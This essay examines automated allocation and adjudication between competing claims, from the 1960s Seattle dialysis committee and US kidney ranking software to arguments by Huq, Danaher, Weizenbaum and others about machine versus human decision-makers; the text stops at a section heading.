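# Automated decisions between people's competing claims, and who answers for them

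## What it means for a machine to decide between people

An automated decision between competing claims is a ranking or ruling that a formula, a statistical model or a language model produces when several people's claims to something can't all be met in full. In the United States, an algorithm has chosen kidney recipients since 1987, according to the Marketplace interview *Who gets a kidney transplant?*. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article on algorithms and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, mentions software that prioritizes homeless people waiting for housing. Most of the arguments about such systems predate them, and many go back to a committee in Seattle that used no computer.

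### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a U-shaped tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that doctors could connect the patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. People with kidney failure could now survive if they got time on a machine. *What Scribner Wrought* (2009), Sanford's legal history of dialysis, recounts that the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. Its founders thought that physicians should not choose alone among the medically suitable patients, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous people to choose: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon.

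The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) gave the fullest contemporary account of their method in a *Life* magazine article that drew on all seven members. Doctors screened the candidates first and advised the committee to turn away everyone over 45 and all children. The members then excluded everyone from outside the state of Washington, reasoning that the state's taxpayers had paid for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary, but they had to start somewhere. They then listed factors to consider for the remaining candidates, including age, sex, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential", but gave them no weights. One of the doctors who briefed them said later that there were no guidelines and "we really dumped it on them."

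Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were competing for two places, and the center's medical director told the members to treat all five as equally urgent. The committee soon had doubts about a housewife from Walla Walla, because her husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. A small businessman was active in his church, which the surgeon took as a sign of character. An aircraft worker had six children. The labor leader thought that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six, and the surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the aircraft worker and the small businessman. Alexander concluded that candidates had a better chance if they had many children, had little money and fell ill when few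 others were dying of the same disease.

David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier made the best-known objection in a 1967 law review article. As Sanford reports it, they called the process an "ethical muddle, and worse", and said the members had judged people by the values of a middle-class suburb and would have had little use for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Sanders and Dukeminier could forgive wide discretion while dialysis was still experimental, but they argued that once it worked, justice required a fair process that people could see. They considered several other ways of choosing and did not know which was best, but they preferred any of them to case-by-case comparisons of social worth.

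This objection conflates what the members counted with how they counted it, which was in private and afresh each time. Publishing the criteria ends the secrecy but does not change what is counted. A printed table that gave ten points for churchgoing would be no better. The fault does not seem to lie with laypeople as such, either. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, recalls that Shaldon, a London physician, thought long-term dialysis best suited patients with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income.

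Funding ended the committee's work. By 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations covered every suitable patient whom doctors referred to the center, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with permanent kidney failure who qualified for social security. Organs for transplant stayed scarce, so somebody still had to choose who received them and explain on what basis. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), part of its ethics code, sets urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life as the criteria for physicians, and rules out social worth.

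Medical criteria are easier to defend than churchgoing as a criterion, but they still involve value judgements. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds*, a study based on interviews, points out that a good prognosis can be as much a matter of luck as the gifts that make someone useful to society. Choosing by prognosis reflects a view about what people are owed, and that view needs a defence too.

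### Claims, and other reasons to help someone

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the philosopher John Broome's "Fairness" (1990). Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. According to Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*, a claim may rest on a need, a right such as a property right, a debt of gratitude, or several of these at once. Broome offers no complete theory of where claims come from, and many needs don't create a claim. Someone who needs an onion for dinner has a claim to it against almost nobody, except perhaps a neighbour she has helped before.

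Much of the Seattle list does not meet this definition. A candidate's future service to society is a reason to save him, but the benefit goes to society, and any duty to save him for that reason is not owed to him. His six children matter a great deal, but that duty is owed to them. The clearest example came from the lawyer on the committee, who asked what the members would do if a very rich man offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place for his candidate. Accepting might well have done the most good overall, but the reason for accepting would not have been anything owed to that candidate. The other members refused to consider the idea.

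Fairness, for Broome, requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, work this through with a debt. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio, and has only 40 left. He promised repayment to both, so their claims are equally strong, and differ only in amount. Equal strength calls for equal satisfaction:

$$\frac{40}{20+60} = 50\%, \quad \text{so Abram gets } 10 \text{ and Benvolio gets } 30.$$

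Paying them 5 and 15 would be just as fair on Broome's account, since each would get a quarter of his due and fairness only concerns how fully each claim is met compared with the other. Romeo should hand over all he has because of a separate requirement that claims be satisfied. Wintein and Heilmann think this requirement is also part of fairness, and build their own theory around it.

Broome's principle of fairness is that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. If two people have equally strong claims to one kidney, which can't be divided, the only way to obey the principle is to give it to neither, which would plainly be wrong, as Castro notes in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*. The good the kidney can do therefore outweighs fairness, although Broome thinks a lottery recovers some of the lost fairness.

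The theory also leaves open what a given claim is a claim *to*, and the answer can change whose claim is stronger. Piller's example is life-saving treatment for the young and the old. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's claim is stronger, but if sick people simply have a claim to treatment, age makes no difference. Anyone who includes age in a scoring formula has taken a side on this question, knowingly or not.

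### Ranking, ruling and checking

The Seattle committee was allocating, which means ranking people for a scarce good. Each candidate's chances depended on who else was dying that month. All five may have had excellent claims, but three lost even though no one had found them in the wrong.

Adjudication is deciding a dispute between parties who each assert a right against the other. Suppose Romeo denies that he ever borrowed from Abram. A judge has to find out what happened and how the law applies, rather than rank the two men, and if Abram is right then Romeo is wrong. A distinction from Wintein and Heilmann fits this difference between adjudicating and ranking fairly well. Abram's claim is what they call absolute: he should get his 20 whoever else is around. A notional claim is to a share that depends on comparison. If Anna worked one day a week on a joint project worth 20 and Beta worked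 three, Anna's fair share is 5, and she has no complaint about the other 15. A litigant usually asserts an absolute claim, whereas a patient on a waiting list can, in practice, press only for her proper place relative to the others. A mistaken ruling therefore takes from someone a thing that was already his, while a mistaken ranking puts someone in the wrong place in a queue, which may kill her.

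In a benefit check, an official or a program compares one applicant with a fixed standard, such as an income limit, and the result does not depend on anyone else's claim. An error can still ruin her. The Seattle center also used tests of this kind. By 1965, Sanford writes, it expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years.

The line between eligibility and allocation is less clear than these definitions suggest. Seattle's rule against treating children was partly a medical standard, since the doctors feared that the treatment would terrify children and perhaps stunt their growth. But they also thought it a mistake to accept children and then have to reject heads of families. When an eligibility rule exists because there is too little to go round, the people who wrote it have already made an allocation.

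### Kinds of system, and how much people hand over to them

The simplest system is a fixed formula. People choose the criteria and their weights, and the program adds up a score. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* explains that, up to a certain complexity, a person can follow such a procedure step by step and see how each input changes the output.

A statistical model works from past cases instead. Programmers give it examples and feedback, and it develops its own way of sorting new cases, which even the programmers may find hard to reconstruct. A spam filter can do well by counting words such as "click" and "guarantee", regardless of what a message means. COMPAS, a program that Castro discusses, uses 137 data points about a defendant to predict whether he will commit another crime. The record of past cases is also incomplete. For example, if a program rejects job applicants before the interview,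 nobody finds out how they would have done.

A language model is also a statistical model, but it is trained largely to predict how text continues, using enormous quantities of text. A court could give it both sides' submissions, without a scoring sheet, and get back a ruling with reasons. Those reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the ruling, and the losing party has no table of weights to look up. In practice, systems can combine these kinds of model, and a formula may well include a statistical prediction as one of its terms.

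These systems differ in how much of the decision people leave to them. Some only provide information, as when courts use COMPAS predictions as one input in setting bail or sentencing offenders. Others produce a ranking that people act on. Others draft a decision for an official to approve, and some make the decision without anyone reviewing it before it takes effect.

David G. Robinson, who wrote a book about the US kidney allocation system, told Marketplace that software automatically ranks the patients and that offers then go to each patient's medical team. The team may decline because the patient is not ready, is out of town, or hopes for a better kidney, and the offer then passes to the next patient on the list. These choices are, as Robinson says, "a big human ingredient", but each team decides only for its own patient. In his description, nobody compares two patients' files to check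 whether the list has them in the right order, so the ranking comes close to being the decision between them. The scores always produce an order, even when there is little to choose between patients. Data scientists at the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that manages US organ allocation, told Robinson that they could calculate scores to 15 decimal places, far past the point where a difference means anything medically.

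Committees also delegate decisions gradually. The Seattle members lacked information about candidates, so they agreed to hire a social worker, a vocational counselor and a psychiatrist to report on them. Alexander wondered whether those three would then make the real choice.

### Explaining, correcting, bearing consequences

Accountability means having to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it, and one of these obligations can easily exist without the others. The minister on the Seattle committee, who tended to favour candidates with younger children, told Alexander that he often wondered what he would say if he met a man he had voted against, and that he would tell the man his reasons. Giving reasons to the person affected is the part of accountability called answerability. But the man could have died within weeks even after a full and honest explanation. Alexander describes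 no appeal, and the members had voted to keep their names secret, so no one outside the committee could make them correct a decision or bear consequences for it.

The members' names were deliberately kept secret. The housewife thought that only anonymous members could shield the medical profession. The surgeon slept better after a committee vote than after a decision about one of his own patients. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the minister, John Darrah, at first refused to "play God" but changed his mind when a doctor told him that the candidates were dying anyway and that the committee would only be choosing who got a chance of more life.

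A dialysis programme in the Western Cape, South Africa, later provided much of what Seattle had lacked. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes its guidelines, which provide for public access to the methods, appeals in individual cases, and revision of the rules as new evidence comes in. A patient there gets an explanation and some chance of correction, but these provisions set no penalty for a committee member who makes a bad decision.

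A decision made by formula can be fairly easy to explain and correct. A program can print the points behind each score, and an official can run it again with the right data. But a program has no job or reputation to lose, so either some person or institution faces consequences for a wrong decision, or no one does.

People disagree about how much it matters whether a person or a machine decides between competing claims. Some think society owes claimants only the right result, by the same standard for everyone, so the decision should go to whichever reaches that result more reliably. Others think a person who must lose out to somebody else can also demand that a human being make the decision and answer to her for it, however good the machine is.

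## The case for letting automated systems decide

People who want machines to make these decisions argue mostly from the faults of the people who make them now. Human decision-makers disagree with one another, don't disclose their criteria, and are slow and expensive, and some of them suffer from having to choose. Each of these four complaints supports a separate argument for automation, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

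### Like claims, different answers

If two people have equally strong claims, neither should lose because she happened to come before a different official. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give this kind of variation its name: noise is unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical. Bias, by contrast, is error that leans the same way on average. Suppose five years is the right sentence for some crime. If every judge in a court gives seven, the court has bias and no noise. If half the judges give three and half give seven, the court has noise and no bias. The average is then exactly right, and every defendant gets the wrong sentence. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

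$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The harsh court scores $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$ and the divided court $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$, so they are equally bad on this measure. A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its noise is zero and any remaining error is bias.

American sentencing shows how much human judgement can vary. Federal judges once had to sentence within guidelines, which the law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), calls "a very elementary algorithm". In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. One study Huq cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant who happened to be assigned a harsh judge could get six months more. Huq grants that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without some view of what punishment is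 for, but it is hard to think of a view on which a sentence should depend on which judge is assigned.

A figure from the transplant system is larger but harder to interpret. KSAT's *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain on a large study that found "about a 16-fold variation" between US centers in how quickly a patient gets a transplant. The variation arises because each center decides which patients to list and which offered kidneys to accept. It can't come from a committee ranking patients badly, because software already ranks them.

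Discretion doesn't explain all of the disparity in access to transplants. *Center Variation is the Major Driver*, by Stewart, Robinson and colleagues, found that local supply and demand still affected access, but that differences between centers were the largest source of disparity. Those differences can be wide even within a single region. *Center-Level Probability of Kidney Transplant Varies Considerably for Waitlisted Patients*, by King, Husain and colleagues (2019), found that in the region with the widest range, the chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney varied from 2.0% to 67.2%, depending on the center.

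Much of the difference between centers comes from their willingness to take imperfect kidneys. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* compares 193 centers using a median odds ratio. This is the typical ratio between the odds of acceptance at the more willing and the less willing of two randomly chosen centers offered the same kind of kidney. The ratio is 2.86 when blood tests suggest that the donor's kidneys were working poorly, and it ranges from 2.06 to 4.86 across the types of imperfect kidney studied. Some of this variation reflects skill. Husain points out that certain surgeons have more experience with extra arteries or with organs from older, sicker donors, and a surgeon without that experience may be right to say no. Center practice therefore seems to explain more of the 16-fold difference than geography does, but it is still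 unclear how much of center practice is free choice.

The stakes of that choice are clearer for hearts. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* describes a study of 9,628 heart transplant candidates. After adjustment for donor, patient and geography, centers accepted between 12.3% and 61.5% of the hearts offered to their first-ranked patients. Each 10% rise in a center's acceptance rate was associated with a 27% lower death rate on its waiting list, and survival after transplant was no worse.

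These figures support consistency as an aim, but they also show that automating the ranking doesn't achieve it. A rule that forced every center to accept the same kidneys would remove the variation but also send difficult organs to surgeons who can't use them. The US transplant network (OPTN, 2016) similarly says of equal access that some patients have so few compatible donors that equalizing their chances may be impossible, and that perfect equity may be undesirable if it wastes organs or worsens results.

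One objection is that a formula can be consistently wrong. When there are sixteen judges or two hundred transplant centers, a person treated badly by one may do better with another. Husain says that patients turned down at one center sometimes get a transplant elsewhere. If a single national formula has a bad weight in it, they have nowhere else to go. Huq replies that a uniform error is at least easier to fix, since programmers can correct a biased tool centrally, while no one can quickly correct the habits of thousands of officials.

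Another worry is that two cases may look alike on a form but not be alike. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a commentary on Zoe McCallum's article of the same name, Downes (2026) holds that people sense differences they can't name or give as a reason. They may well, but that doesn't explain noise. If judges were picking up real differences between defendants, they would tend to agree about the same defendant, and it would matter little which judge heard the case.

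Human deciders could also become more consistent without automation. The average of $n$ independent judgements has only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the noise of one, so averaging separate assessments by four officials would halve the noise. Few public bodies could afford four officials per file, however. Some automated systems are also noisy. A language model can give different answers to the same dispute on two runs, or after a rewording that keeps the meaning, so the consistency argument is strongest for fixed formulas.

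### Criteria in writing

Supporters of formulas think that people who may lose are entitled to know the criteria beforehand, while they can still object to them. A program can't add up a score until someone has fixed the weights. The Seattle committee never had to decide how much weight to give churchgoing relative to a sixth child, but a programmer who wanted to reproduce its choices would have had to ask. A committee can publish its criteria too, but it can then apply different ones, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

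In US kidney allocation, a formula ranks patients by stated rules, so a patient can find out how it treats a year of waiting. Transplant centers' decisions to decline kidneys are much less visible. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* reports that a center may decline a kidney on a patient's behalf without telling her about the offer or the reason. Centers often refuse because of a general practice rather than a judgment about what the kidney would do for that patient. A quarter of transplanted deceased-donor kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 other candidates.

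Many automated systems are harder to inspect than a published formula. Statistical models are often opaque, and their owners may keep the details secret for business reasons. Huq answers that other people's minds are opaque too, and that experts have ways to investigate a model. They can change one fact in a claimant's file and see whether the result changes, or build a simpler model that approximates the complicated one. Designers can also choose a type of model that is easier to interpret.

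This reply shows that a learned model need not be more opaque than a judge, but the openness argument was supposed to give a reason to prefer the machine. Testing supplies part of that reason, because an investigator can run a thousand altered files through a program overnight, which would be impractical with a committee. However, the investigator needs access, which the program's owner can refuse. The openness argument is therefore strong for a published formula, but for other systems it depends on who is allowed to examine them.

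### Decisions that come too late

Suppose Romeo owes Abram 20 and a lawyer would cost Abram 30. Abram has a right to the money, but enforcing it would leave him worse off. Delay can also defeat a claim, as when a disabled applicant wins her benefits after several years without them, because a claim to support is usually a claim to have it when it is needed. If human deciders are too few or too expensive, insisting on them denies some claims altogether.

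The legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review) that people can wait years for a ruling in some administrative systems, and that eBay already offers users a fully automated way to settle disputes. The head of civil justice in England and Wales predicts in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) that AI will let courts deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost.

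The argument from speed applies far more to disputes and benefit checks than to allocation. Ranking patients faster does not increase the supply of kidneys, although speed matters once an organ has been removed from the donor.

Critics fear a two-tier system in which the rich get judges and everyone else gets software that doesn't work very well. There is some evidence for the concern about poor software. Willison (2025) quotes the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who says that most people in the United States can't afford legal representation and calls it a scandal that cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many who represent themselves. Those tools helped litigants rather than deciding their cases, but a tool that misleads a litigant about the law could also mislead a court that relied on it. Supporters would reply that the fair comparison is with what poor claimants get today, which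 is often no decision at all. That seems right for someone who would otherwise give up, but it is a poor excuse for a government that has badly underfunded its tribunals and then offers software as the remedy.

Making decisions cheaper can also hurt the people subject to them. Huq observes that automation lowers the cost of each exercise of state power. In October 2013 Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS for unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a later essay by Huq, reports that MiDAS had tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015 and that about 85% of those tags, or roughly 34,000, were false. Human investigators could hardly have made so many accusations so fast. The unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million because state law set large penalties for fraud.

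### Sparing people the choice

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies distribute goods when a shortage means some people will die, using dialysis as one example. They separated the decision about how much of a good to provide from the decision about who gets it. Every way of picking recipients violates some value the society claims to hold. A market lets the rich buy survival, a committee has to compare people's worth, and a lottery ignores differences that seem to matter. Societies therefore tend to switch methods once the current one's flaws become too obvious. Calabresi and Bobbitt also described "aresponsible" agencies, such as juries, which decide without giving reasons so that no one has to state the values behind the result.

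The philosopher John Danaher proposes machines for a similar role in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Moral considerations often conflict so that every option leaves something important undone, and the person who chooses has to live with that. Danaher thinks people cope in three ways. They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and bear the psychological consequences, which Danaher calls "responsibilisation". Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, as the Seattle doctors did when they "dumped it" on the committee. A machine has no conscience to trouble, so delegating the choice to one leaves less of a burden.

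Letting an automated system decide creates a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems fitting although no one can fairly be blamed. Most writers on the subject want to close such gaps. Danaher welcomes some of them, and argues that people get the relief of handing over a decision only if they accept the gap. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, praised the argument despite having written about the need to close accountability gaps. The reviewer noted that it concerns moral responsibility more than legal liability. A hospital could in principle still owe compensation for a faulty ranking even if no doctor had reason to feel guilty about it.

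One objection is that the discomfort of choosing is useful. Someone who has to pick two people out of five has a reason to ask why there are only two places. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought the choice of how much to supply was the one societies were most eager to forget. Danaher's defenders can answer that people can still campaign for more machines or more donors after software has taken over the ranking. A long public waiting list might motivate people as much as a committee's distress would.

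The relief is also incomplete, because somebody has to set the weights. A panel that decides how much a patient's age should count has in effect decided that some people will die sooner, though it doesn't know their names. That is probably easier to live with than the Seattle votes, but the more openly the panel makes the choice, the less relief there is. Calabresi and Bobbitt's juries spared people by giving no reasons. Supporters of automation who praise formulas for putting the criteria in writing can't also count on the full relief of a decision that nobody seems to have made.

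Finally, this relief benefits the person who would otherwise decide. Sparing a doctor distress is worthwhile, but it isn't part of the doctor's duty to the patient. It could be enough to justify using a machine that decides at least as well as the doctor, but not one that decides worse.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq asks whether the state owes people a human decision, as European data protection law partly assumes. He considers only tasks suited to machine learning, where there are many decisions to make, plenty of past data, and a measurable outcome to predict, such as whether a defendant will return for trial.

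For tasks like these, Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. Machines tend to make fewer errors. Human judgment can also harm dignity, since an official who assesses a stranger in a few minutes may humiliate or dislike her, and software does neither. The Seattle committee's discussion of the two widows illustrates the problem. Nor does the state always explain decisions made by humans. The Supreme Court, for example, turns away appeals without giving reasons. Officials also generalize from groups, while a model can take account of individual facts. Requiring human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective program for finding defective water pipes, and far fewer were found once people made the decisions instead.

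Huq thinks the state does owe people a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so about 30% of the defendants it gives a 30% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly. The tool must not depend on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality in ways that he admits need more work. In his essay for Psyche, he favors compulsory audits or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits to enforce these requirements.

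His most surprising claim is that human appeals may do harm. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a share $e$ of the decisions that reach appeal are wrong, and that a human reviewer errs in a share $r$ of cases whatever the machine said. Before the appeals, the proportion of wrong results is $e$. Afterwards it is $r$. Appeals reduce error only if

$$r < e.$$

If 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 100 of them were entitled to the benefit, a reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time approves 85 of those 100, but also 135 of the 900 who were not entitled. The appeals therefore raise the number of errors from 100 to 150.

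Huq cites evidence that reviewers often do worse than the tool they correct. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for statistical over clinical prediction in 1954, and more recent studies found that probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. Huq also doubts that the right people appeal, because whether someone complains may depend more on money and know-how than on the merits of the case. If wealthy parents contest their children's exam grades more often than poor parents do, appeals could widen the gap between rich and poor students.

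The inequality also shows that the argument fails when the machine is bad, because $e$ is then large and even a mediocre reviewer helps. In Michigan, people working with MiDAS made false findings of fraud about 44% of the time, against 85% for the algorithm alone. Huq remarks that 44% is not much better than flipping a coin. The comparison is rough because the two groups of claims may have differed, but a claimant facing a large penalty would surely still prefer to have a person involved.

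Appeals also help when the mistake is easy to check, because $r$ is then close to zero. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee checked the result and found the error. Huq would ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not merely whether it was wrong about her. He points out that criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But they also let convicted people appeal. Accepting a risk of error in advance is different from leaving an error in place after someone has found it. If Taylor had a claim to that assistance, better data next year does not satisfy it. Audits are the right way to discover that 85% of accusations are false, but someone must still return the money taken from the people who were wrongly accused.

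His doubt about appeals is stronger when goods are scarce. When a reviewer wrongly moves one patient up a waiting list, another patient moves down, and she isn't there to object. Correcting a mistaken blood test is still worth doing, but a reviewer's sympathy for the patient who appeals is a poor guide to who should move up.

Huq himself sets a larger limit by excluding ethical decisions and "moral questions of priority, distribution, and belonging". He cites a hip replacement study in which a model could predict which patients would live long enough to benefit, but could not determine who among them should come first. His argument therefore supports using a machine for the predictions inside an organ or housing score, with people setting the weights. He also thought it hard to see how machine judges could handle difficult lawsuits.

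That limit rests on what machines could do in 2020. Huq wrote that he saw no reason to expect machines to make ethical decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models now readily answer ethical questions, and researchers have begun to compare their rulings with those of judges. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right. If poor performance is the only objection to a machine judge, the objection disappears once the machine performs well, and anyone who still wants a human to decide needs another reason.

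## The case for reserving these decisions for people

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions, and might get some of them right, but argued that people ought not to give them the job. Better machines would not meet this objection, because it did not depend on their mistakes. Philosophers and lawyers have since offered more precise arguments for keeping a person in charge. Some rule out every machine judge, while others rule out only machines that nobody can understand. Several apply equally to human offices that work from forms and rulebooks.

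### Weizenbaum and McCarthy on judges

Weizenbaum created the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in 1966. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) recounts that he was greatly worried when its users came to believe it was intelligent. His opponent was John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity".

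Weizenbaum objected to computers acting as judges, however intelligent they became. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a draft review of his book, he pointed out that he had set no upper limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that people learn what they know by growing up among other people, while a computer gets its knowledge some other way, so its intelligence must remain "alien" to a certain range of human affairs, including judging. In his view, a machine would reach even its correct rulings "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

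McCarthy offered a counterexample in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). People who are both deaf and blind have very different experience from everyone else, he wrote, yet many arrive at "surprisingly similar" views of the world. He also asked what "obscenity" meant and how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing it. In his published review, *An Unreasonable Book*, he stood by the question about judges, provided it concerned what we could *eventually* tell a computer, and especially what one person can reliably teach another. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round* (1986), he still saw no limit to how well people might come to understand human beings and put that understanding into a program.

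The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because someone who is deaf and blind still has parents, gets hungry, fears death and can end up in court, none of which is true of a computer. But McCarthy's demand for a definition was fair, because anyone who wants to keep some tasks from machines needs a reason that shows which tasks those are.

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) takes the same objection further. Moor, a philosopher, thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat the sick better than anyone in the village, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. A record of results shows whether a decision-maker is competent when there is a clear right answer, as in betting on horses. For other decisions, people can examine the reasons offered. Moor could imagine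 a computer that supported its rulings with precedents and a superb theory of justice, and Weizenbaum had not shown why everyone should reject those reasons.

The only decisions Moor would have kept from computers are those about what our basic goals and values should be and which of them come first. He expected this to restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values, but it restricts them a good deal when people's claims compete. To choose between a patient who would live longer with a kidney and one who has waited longer for it, somebody has to put one value ahead of the other. People do this when they set the weights in a fixed formula, but possibly nobody has done it for a learned model, in which case Moor's exception covers much of what the model does.

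Weizenbaum also objected to computers as psychotherapists, because he feared that their patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. A claimant might feel the same about being scored. Weizenbaum gave no evidence for this prediction, though, and he thought that many surgeons already treat patients as objects. His simplest rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes, was "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy did not object to it. The rule would forbid ranking patients by churchgoing, whether a program or the Seattle committee did it. An argument for reserving these decisions for people has to name something that the losing claimant should get and that only a person can give.

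### Answerability

In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or look after himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted to take him into her apartment. The manager of her building asked a company called CoreLogic to screen him, and its program, CrimSAFE, reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record. The report did not give the offence, the date or the outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of anything, but the manager turned him away.

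Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, see two wrongs here. The Arroyos lost a home together, and they also lost the chance to argue, because the manager did not know the reasons either. Catherine Taylor, whom a background check had confused with another woman, at least knew that she had to disprove a drug charge. The moral argument behind such complaints runs roughly like this:

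1. Whoever rejects a person's claim owes her the reasons.
2. Giving reasons includes listening to her reply and changing the decision if the reply is good.
3. A reply cannot persuade a machine.
4. So a machine should not be the one to reject her claim.

A human being rejected Mikhail, which is an obvious difficulty for this case. A printout of the supposed record would have helped his mother more than the manager did. Machines also respond to replies in a way. If an official corrects a wrong date and runs the program again, the result may change, and a language model can read an objection and revise its ruling.

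Defenders can answer that a program can take in a correction, such as "You have counted my income wrongly," but a formula has no way to respond to a challenge to its criterion, such as "You shouldn't be counting my income at all." A language model may well change its ruling when it receives such a challenge, but it may also do so when the challenge is a bad one, and nobody has then been persuaded or is ready to defend the new ruling.

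That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The loser needs someone who can be persuaded and has the power to act on it. An official who hears her out, knows the criteria and can change the result is enough to satisfy premise 2, even if software made the original decision. The argument therefore counts against machine decisions that no person can reopen. It also counts against opaque systems at every stage, because an official who can't find out why the program rejected a claim is in the same position as the Arroyos' building manager. Mystal (2026) makes this complaint about courts in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, arguing that lawyers can't challenge a model's reasoning on appeal when a company keeps the model secret.

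Hearing people's objections may also lead to more errors. Moor imagined driverless cars that crash more often when people override them, and thought it could then be right to make overriding impossible. Huq has a similar doubt about human appeals. Someone who thinks reasons matter only because they improve decisions should accept this argument wherever the evidence supports it. But answerability is supposed to be something the loser can demand for herself, and its defenders will tolerate some extra errors to provide it, though they rarely say how many.

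When a donated kidney goes to someone else, even a good objection from the patient who was passed over usually comes too late, because the surgeon has already transplanted the kidney. She can still argue with the people who wrote the rule, and if they agree with her, the next patient benefits.

### Role reversal

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect machines to keep improving. Their argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) therefore rests on democratic equality, and is meant to hold even against a machine that makes fewer mistakes than any judge.

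1. In a democracy, nobody should judge others from a position above judgement.
2. A judge avoids that position only if she and the person she judges could in principle change places.
3. A machine can't stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
4. So a machine should not judge people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she might have been in his place, and when she convicts him she accepts that other citizens could one day do the same to her. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants in it.

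Publishing the code does nothing to meet this argument. A machine that everyone understood perfectly would still be immune from its own rulings. It is the only argument of the five that rules out a transparent, accurate and lawfully authorised machine judge simply because it is a machine. (Whether existing law already requires a human tribunal is a separate question.)

But many human judges would fail the test too. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a judge who decides where a child will live will never be a child again. If equality requires that the judge and the person judged could change places, these courts are illegitimate, and hardly anyone believes that. Defenders could relax the requirement so that a judge only has to live under the law in general. The immigration judge would then pass, but so would the people who write a formula for allocating kidneys, since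 any of them may need one some day. They may meet the ideal better than a bedside committee would, because they choose the rule before they know whether they will be patients.

So the role-reversal argument is weak against a fixed formula for ranking patients and stronger against a machine that forms its own judgement of a particular defendant. How much stronger depends on whether being judged by an equal matters apart from the result. If a jury and a program convicted equally few innocent people, most defendants would probably choose the jury, and that doesn't seem irrational. But if the jury convicted twice as many innocent people as the program, an innocent defendant would be foolish to choose it for the sake of democratic equality. The theory doesn't specify how much worse the jury must be before a defendant should prefer the program.

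People can judge others badly even when they could end up in the same position. Any member of the Seattle committee that chose patients for dialysis could have developed kidney disease, yet the committee still counted a man's churchgoing in his favor.

### Individual attention

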